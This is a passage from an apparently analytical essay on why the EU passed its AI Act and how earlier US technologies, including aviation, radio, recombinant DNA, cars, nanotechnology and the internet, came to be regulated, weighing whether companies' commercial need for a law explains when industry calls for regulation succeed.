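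Corporate Europe Observatory complains in *Coded for Privileged Access* that negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. That criticism is reasonable if the final law is compared with Parliament's version, but the companies still lost ground relative to the Commission's 2021 proposal, because they ended up with duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of revenue, that the Commission had not proposed.

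Lobbying then moved to the code. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports a claim by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group, LobbyControl, that Google, OpenAI and other large companies had privileged access to its drafting. The feedback workshops had more than 1,000 participants, so the companies were not the only ones consulted. Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

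### Did the industry calls matter?

Ronit Justo-Hanani, a public policy scholar at Tel Aviv University, studied the EU's move from ethics guidelines to binding law in a 2022 article in *Policy Sciences*. She attributes the move to global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure and the policy preferences of actors inside the EU.

American officials cited competition with China as a reason to avoid regulation, so competition alone can't explain why Europe acted differently. But European politicians had fewer large AI companies to protect and could hope to compete by making AI that people trusted. The European Commission estimated 2016 investment in AI at about €3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1 billion in North America, and admitted that Europe was weak in consumer platforms. France and Germany became much more cautious about regulation once they had promising model developers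 of their own.

The institutional part of Justo-Hanani's account fits the record better. Parliament kept asking for legislation, the new Commission president needed its votes, and the Commission could write the bill and argue for it until it passed. Nobody in Washington was in a similar position. However, Justo-Hanani's article appeared two years before the Act became law, so it can't explain the later compromise on general-purpose models.

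The industry calls arguably mattered too. Google and IBM both asked for rules tied to particular uses a few weeks before the Commission proposed something similar, and both had people in the expert group. Their public support also made it harder for opponents to say that regulation would ruin the industry. But the German commission had already recommended risk-based rules in October 2019, and EU product law had worked that way for years. Companies probably influenced the form of the Act more than the decision to have one. For example, they had lobbied to check high-risk systems themselves, and the Act allows this for most uses.

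### A slow law, then a delay

At the end of 2020, the EU had the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but on AI in general it had only guidelines and a White Paper. The United States had guidelines and a memorandum. An observer at the time could easily have concluded that neither would pass a general AI law.

The Act took almost 38 months from proposal to signature, more than twice the average for laws agreed at first reading. Parliament's committees argued until December 2021 over which of them should lead, and Parliament put two of them in charge jointly.

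In July 2026, weeks before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The product safety template had let the Commission write the law quickly, but it left companies dependent on specifications that the standards bodies had not finished. The duties on hiring software will start to apply almost 11 years after Parliament first asked for a law.

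Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claim that the omnibus largely resulted from lobbying, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that five American companies spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025. The missing standards were a real problem, but they don't explain every change, since lawmakers also weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use.

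The same amendment added the ban on apps that make fake nudes. The ban followed a scandal the previous winter, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children.

### What Europe says about the four explanations

The European case weakens the argument that nobody could define AI well enough to regulate it. The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, which the EU left until last and found hardest to agree on.

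Low public attention also looks less decisive. Von der Leyen made her promise without an AI disaster or much public demand. The Dutch government resigned after tax officials, relying partly on risk-scoring software, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, but that was in January 2021, 18 months after her promise. The ban on fake nudes is a much better example of a law that followed visible harm.

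Institutions are the best-supported explanation, because the EU had one body responsible for the proposal, a legal method to copy and no president who could veto the result. But a clear route to legislation helps only if the people in charge want to use it. A British government with a majority faces fewer actors who can block its proposals than the Commission does, yet Britain had no general AI law when the EU's came into force in August 2024.

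Large companies could weaken and delay the AI Act but could not stop it, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that industry influence explains the lack of AI law. But most of these companies were American and were lobbying foreign politicians. They had far more jobs, donations and national pride to offer in Washington, so their failure to stop the act is weak evidence about their power at home.

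## How earlier technologies came to be regulated

American companies asked Congress to regulate them long before AI existed, and some succeeded. Airlines got a federal law in 1926 and radio stations in 1927. One possible reason is that these companies could hardly do business without a law, whereas AI companies in 2014–20 could. Genetic engineering, cars, nanotechnology and the commercial internet help test this idea. In each case, it also matters whether it was clear what to regulate, whether one institution was in charge and whether the public could see any harm.

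### Airlines that wanted inspectors

In the early 1920s, people in most of the United States could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it without a licence or an inspection. The public associated flying with stunts and crashes, and with some reason. In 1920 about one in six of the Post Office's airmail pilots died on the job.

This fear cost the industry money. A careful manufacturer could not convincingly show passengers that its planes were safer than a stunt pilot's, but a government certificate could. Executives also worried that each state would write its own rules. In 1921 more than fifty of them asked the president for federal leadership. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it.

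Congress still took five years to legislate. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes a divided aviation lobby, public suspicion of an "aviation trust" after wasteful spending in the First World War, and politicians who wanted to leave the subject to the states. Congressional committees that already handled part of aviation would not give it up. Hoover also mishandled the drafting of one bill and offended members whose help he needed. Most of these problems would have been familiar to anyone working on an AI bill in 2026, although aeroplanes are easier to define than AI.

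Two events in 1925 helped bring about federal regulation of aviation. In February the Kelly Act let the Post Office hire private companies to fly the mail. This gave airlines a dependable income, but it also meant that pilots without federal licenses would carry the mail. In September the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 people, and General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses and recommended an aviation bureau in the Commerce Department. According to Downs, Coolidge then told congressional leaders he wanted a law that carried out the report and went no further. He signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

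The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* reports that the first rules appeared on 31 December 1926, with a $500 fine for owners, pilots and mechanics who failed to apply for the required licences.

MacCracken, the first regulator, had helped to draft the act and had been an airline's general counsel, according to the FAA. Airlines wanted rules strict enough to reassure nervous passengers, which reduced the risk of regulatory capture. Favouritism was a bigger problem with government contracts. In 1930 MacCracken chaired meetings about new airmail routes, and most of the contracts went to three large airlines.

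Musk has told this history differently. In the podcast interview that Corporate Crime Reporter quotes, he said that it took a while to get an FAA, that many plane companies had been cutting corners, and that a desperate company tends to cut one and somebody dies. His account fits the FAA fairly well, since Congress created it in 1958 after several disasters, including a collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. But it leaves out the companies that had asked for the first aviation law more than thirty years earlier.

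### Why radio stations needed a traffic policeman

A radio receiver selects a station by its frequency, so if two nearby stations use the same one, listeners hear both jumbled together, often with a whistle. One station can raise its power to drown out the other, but its rival can do the same. This race is much like the one Musk described among AI companies, except that the radio stations suffered the same evening, when the interference drove away their own listeners.

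The US radio law in force in the early 1920s dated from 1912, when most radio users sent Morse code. It required a licence but gave the Secretary of Commerce, then Herbert Hoover, little power to refuse one. In 1923 a court ruled that Hoover had to license every applicant who met the law's basic requirements, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. He could still assign wavelengths, mostly because stations cooperated.

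Hoover held four national conferences on radio between 1922 and 1925. The first asked Congress to give him "adequate legal authority" over transmitting stations, according to the Department of Commerce (1922). Its formal members were mostly officials, academics and engineers, so its request was not quite an industry call. But Radio Broadcast (1922) quotes a Westinghouse representative who told Hoover that some regulation was necessary, and possibly a limit on the number of stations. He thought 15 could probably cover the country. Westinghouse already owned several stations, so a limit would have suited it.

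The need for radio regulation became more obvious as the industry grew. Hoover warned that without stringent rules radio would "die of its own confusion", according to the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio Adopted by the Third National Radio Conference* (1924). By November 1925, 578 stations shared 89 wavelengths and more than 175 applications were waiting, according to the department's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926). A good station cost at least $150,000 to build and often $100,000 a year to run. Few investors would spend that much if a new station could ruin their signal soon afterwards.

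The broadcasters' association asked Congress for a licensing law based on the needs of the public, with "due consideration" for existing stations. The request to consider existing stations fits Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit.

Congress did not act while Hoover's informal system worked reasonably well. He wrote in his memoirs, quoted by the Hoover Institution, that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made it harder to get legislation. Critics of AI companies' voluntary codes suspect a similar effect, but they cannot cite a comparable admission from an official.

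The system collapsed in 1926. In April a federal court in Illinois ruled that Hoover could not restrict a station's frequency, power or hours. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and Hoover stopped trying to impose such limits. Almost 200 new stations went on the air before the following February. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) found 732 stations competing for the 89 wavelengths, an average of more than eight for each. Forty-one stations were using or overlapping channels reserved for Canada, and 129 had chosen frequencies between the authorised ones. Each of those 129 disturbed three wavelengths, its own and the regular ones just above and below.

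Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927, less than eight months after Hoover gave up trying to regulate radio. The act created a commission that could grant licences for up to three years and set each station's frequency, power and hours. The commission had to award licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a standard far vaguer than a compute threshold. Congress could leave the standard vague because it was clear what a transmitter was and one body had the authority to apply the standard.

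Economists disagree about whether radio needed this particular law. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, compares three explanations: that Congress made a mistake, that existing stations wanted valuable privileges, and that Congress was serving the public. The Hoover Institution article suggests that Hoover gave up his powers partly to create the crisis he needed. Stations needed an enforceable rule about who could use a frequency, but judges might have been able to supply one. In November 1926 an Illinois court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer that had moved too close to its frequency, treating the established use of a wavelength somewhat like property.

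### Biologists who asked for caution and then opposed a law

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 AI conference at the same place, which is how the Asilomar AI Principles got their name.

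The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the scientists' advice into guidelines by June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and prohibited some experiments. NIH finished them less than two years after Berg's letter because it did not need a new statute, since it could withdraw a university's grants if researchers broke the rules.

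The guidelines were therefore close to binding for NIH-funded universities, but they remained soft law for private companies. Members of Congress tried to close this gap. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research, and Representative Paul Rogers sponsored a rival bill in the House. Neither became law, and further efforts in 1978 failed.

Many scientists who had supported the pause lobbied against these bills, partly because further work suggested that the weakened bacteria they used were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also feared that politicians would write rigid rules that scientists could not easily relax. Members of Congress disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules, such as those that Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted in 1977. The arguments over AI preemption are very similar. The accident that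 people had feared never happened, and NIH loosened its guidelines within a few years.

In 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided oversight of products among the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agriculture Department, mostly under laws they already enforced. A company needed the FDA's approval for a genetically engineered drug just as it did for any other drug. Pichai's proposal to build on existing AI rules resembles this arrangement.

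By then, some companies wanted more federal oversight. *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that Monsanto executives had visited Vice President George H. W. Bush in late 1986 to ask for regulation of genetically engineered crops, because they thought government approval would reassure the public. The airlines had reasoned in much the same way, but Monsanto got decisions under existing law instead of a new statute.

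### Car companies that resisted

Car safety law is the clearest case of federal regulation that an industry did not need or want. More than 30,000 people had died on American roads every year since the Second World War, and companies had sold plenty of cars without federal safety standards. Ford advertised seat belts in its 1956 models, but many people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

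Car safety legislation started with the government's own fleet in 1964, when Congress required safety features on cars that the federal government bought. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of neglecting dangers they knew about. General Motors had private detectives investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a televised Senate hearing. Six months later President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which both chambers had passed without a dissenting vote.

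Deaths had risen, but they had been very high for years. The scandal gave the public someone to blame and a critic to sympathize with, and Congress had a draft law ready. By then manufacturers had also begun to accept that a federal law was coming, and a single national standard could at least spare them a collection of state rules.

Musk told Rogan in the interview that car companies had fought seat belts "for ten to twenty years", according to Corporate Crime Reporter. This is partly right. Manufacturers did resist compulsory safety equipment, but after several states required belts, they made front lap belts standard in their 1964 models. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968. The fight over airbags lasted almost thirty years, from the first federal proposal in 1969 until front airbags became mandatory in all new passenger cars with the 1998 models.

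### Research money and a light touch

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating machines of this size could escape human control, and asked scientists to give up some lines of research. Like Musk's, his warning came from a famous technologist and described an unprecedented catastrophe involving machines that nobody could yet build.

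Congress responded with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and ordered research into the technology's social and environmental effects. The act put no safety duties on companies. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed 17 years later, has a very similar combination of money, studies and advice.

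Nanotechnology has a more precise definition than AI, usually based on a size of 1 to 100 nanometres, but that definition can cover both sunscreen and computer chips. The public also had no clear cases of injury to cite. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried a voluntary reporting programme in 2008, but few companies joined. In 2017 the agency required makers of some nanoscale chemicals to report basic information once.

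The commercial internet had problems from the start, including fraud and the collection of children's personal data, but the government chose not to regulate it as a whole. The Clinton administration set out this policy in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* of July 1997. Thierer traces the policy to the late 1960s, when the Federal Communications Commission began to separate computer services from the telephone network it controlled. He describes later internet products as "born free". On his account, this history is why an internet company could usually start selling a product before any official had approved it.

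Internet companies did want some laws. In May 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for what a user had posted, partly because it moderated its message boards. Companies could not check every message, and after the ruling, moderating any of them seemed to increase the legal risk. In February 1996 Congress gave companies broad protection from such lawsuits, in a provision now known as Section 230. In 2000 it made electronic signatures valid nationwide, so customers could sign many contracts online.

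Congress passed Section 230 in less than nine months, about as long as the Radio Act took after Hoover's licensing system collapsed. But while the Radio Act placed duties on broadcasters, Section 230 freed internet companies from liability. Companies' need for a law may therefore make Congress act quickly without producing more regulation. Congress did impose one set of duties on internet companies in 1998, requiring websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

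### The cases side by side

The table compares AI with the six earlier technologies. "Need" means that companies could not operate, or could not attract enough customers and investors to grow, without a new law.

| Technology | Did insiders ask for rules? | Clear object? | One institution in charge? | Visible harm? | Did companies need a law? | Main federal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, 1921–26 | Yes | Yes | No, though Hoover wanted the job | Crashes | Yes, to grow | Statute with duties |
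| Radio, 1922–27 | Yes | Yes | Commerce Department, with weak powers | Ruined reception | Yes, especially after July 1926 | Statute with duties |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–86 | Scientists did, then many opposed a statute | Yes | NIH, for research it funded | No | Mostly no | Funding conditions, then existing law |
| Cars, to 1966 | Companies mostly resisted | Yes | No | About 47,000 deaths in 1965 | No | Statute with duties |
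| Nanotechnology, 2000–03 | A few gave warnings | Partly | No | No | No | Research funding |
| Internet, 1995–2000 | Mostly asked for freedom and legal protection | No | No | Fraud, loss of privacy | For a few purposes | Soft law and narrow statutes |
| AI, 2014–20 | Some did | Only for narrow uses | No | Bias and deepfakes, but no catastrophe | No | Research funding and soft law |

Aviation, radio and cars all got broad safety or licensing statutes. In each case it was clear what a law would regulate, and people could see the harm. Bills to regulate recombinant DNA also had a clear subject, but they failed because the research had no victims to point to. The internet did harm people, but there was no single clear thing to regulate, and Congress passed laws on particular problems. Having one institution in charge at the start seems to have mattered less, since Congress gave the Commerce Department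 authority over aviation, and created a radio commission and a car safety agency, once it wanted to regulate those industries.

In this respect AI looks most like nanotechnology, though the institutional arrangements for AI were, if anything, more complicated. According to Thierer, the White House subcommittee on AI that the Obama administration set up in 2016 had to coordinate more than 20 federal agencies and offices.

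The earlier cases also help show whether AI regulation was unusually slow. The airlines' petition and the first radio conference each came about five years before a statute. At the end of 2020, three and a half years had passed since Musk's speech to the governors, and neither earlier request had produced a law that quickly. More than five years had passed since Altman's 2015 post. By December 2026, both men had waited longer than the airlines or the radio stations, and Congress still had not passed a general law on AI developers.

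### Did commercial need make the difference?

According to the commercial need hypothesis, industry calls tend to produce law when companies can't do business without it. The hypothesis doesn't cover laws that companies oppose, so the 1966 car safety act doesn't contradict it. But the act shows that public anger can produce a law without any commercial need.

Aviation and radio fit the hypothesis, but both also had a clear object to regulate and a visible harm, so they can't show which condition mattered most. The timing in radio is more informative. Between 1922 and mid-1926, broadcasters and officials repeatedly asked for a licensing law, and Congress did not pass one. Interference then became much worse, and Congress acted within eight months, although what a transmitter was and who wanted the law had changed little. Public pressure rose along with the industry's need for a law, because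 the interference that was ruining the stations also angered millions of listeners.

Need would plausibly have this effect because companies that lose money every week without a law will keep lobbying after the speeches are over and will accept terms they dislike. Radio owners accepted short licences that gave them no ownership of their wavelengths. By contrast, driverless-car companies could already sell rides in some states, and in 2018 they failed to reach a bargain with the trial lawyers' allies in the Senate. Need may also make a company's request more believable, because legislators can see what the company loses without a law.

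AI developers lost nothing comparable between 2014 and 2020. DeepMind and OpenAI could train models, hire researchers and raise money without a federal licence, and people used AI products without asking for a government certificate. Companies could also settle many legal risks privately, since licence agreements, private contracts and out-of-court settlements govern many disputes over software, according to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*. The kind of law Musk wanted would have slowed developers down to protect against a danger that most of them considered distant.

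A danger decades away doesn't affect this year's sales, even if, as Musk and Altman might have argued, the companies did need a law because a disaster would destroy them along with everyone else. The danger also falls mostly on people outside the company, so even a developer that believed in it would bear the full burden of caution and get only a small part of the benefit. By contrast, a radio station that gave up some freedom in 1927 could expect a clearer signal almost immediately.

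The hypothesis has exceptions. Microsoft didn't need Washington State's facial recognition law to stay in business, yet the law was close to what the company wanted. By 2025 many AI companies said they badly needed relief from differing state laws, which the airlines had also complained about, but Congress didn't grant it. The AI companies could still comply with the few state laws on frontier models, so perhaps their need was weaker than they said. But that explanation may be circular, because anyone can say after a request fails that the companies didn't really need it. A fair test would measure need beforehand, for example by counting the companies that had closed, lost their insurance or stopped selling a product.

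### Where the comparisons break down

Cars, aeroplanes and radio transmitters each do one main thing, and an inspector who learns to check one aeroplane can check the next. AI systems screen job applicants, read scans and write software, and a certificate that reassured a hospital would mean little to a bank. Businesses may therefore come to need AI rules one industry at a time. Makers of medical AI already need the FDA's permission and have good reason to want a predictable process, while a company that recommends films has no such reason. If the need does arise this way, software and electricity would be more useful comparisons for a broad AI law than cars or aeroplanes, and Congress has never put either software or electricity under a single safety regulator.

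Federal funding gave officials power over biology research that they lacked over AI research. Much of the early recombinant DNA research took place in universities that depended on NIH grants, so a few officials could make most researchers follow rules without going through Congress. Airlines also depended on the government, because they needed mail contracts to survive. But private investors and technology companies paid for most of the work at DeepMind and OpenAI. If the government had been their main funder in 2015, an agency could have required them to demonstrate their systems as a condition of the next grant, much as Altman wanted.

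The biologists at Asilomar also controlled much of the work that worried them, so they could stop their own experiments while they waited for rules, and most did. Musk and Altman asked governments to restrain a race their own companies were in, and OpenAI kept building larger models.

A final problem is that these cases are famous. People still discuss the airlines' request partly because it led to a law, and have mostly forgotten the industries that asked for one and didn't get it. Suppose 100 industries had asked for regulation over the past century and 10 had succeeded. If historians remembered all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, the success rate would appear to be 67% instead of 10%. The remembered successes could also share a feature, such as commercial need, that was just as common among the forgotten failures. The change in radio after July 1926 is less exposed to this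 problem, because historians can compare the same industry and the same Congress before and after the licensing system collapsed.
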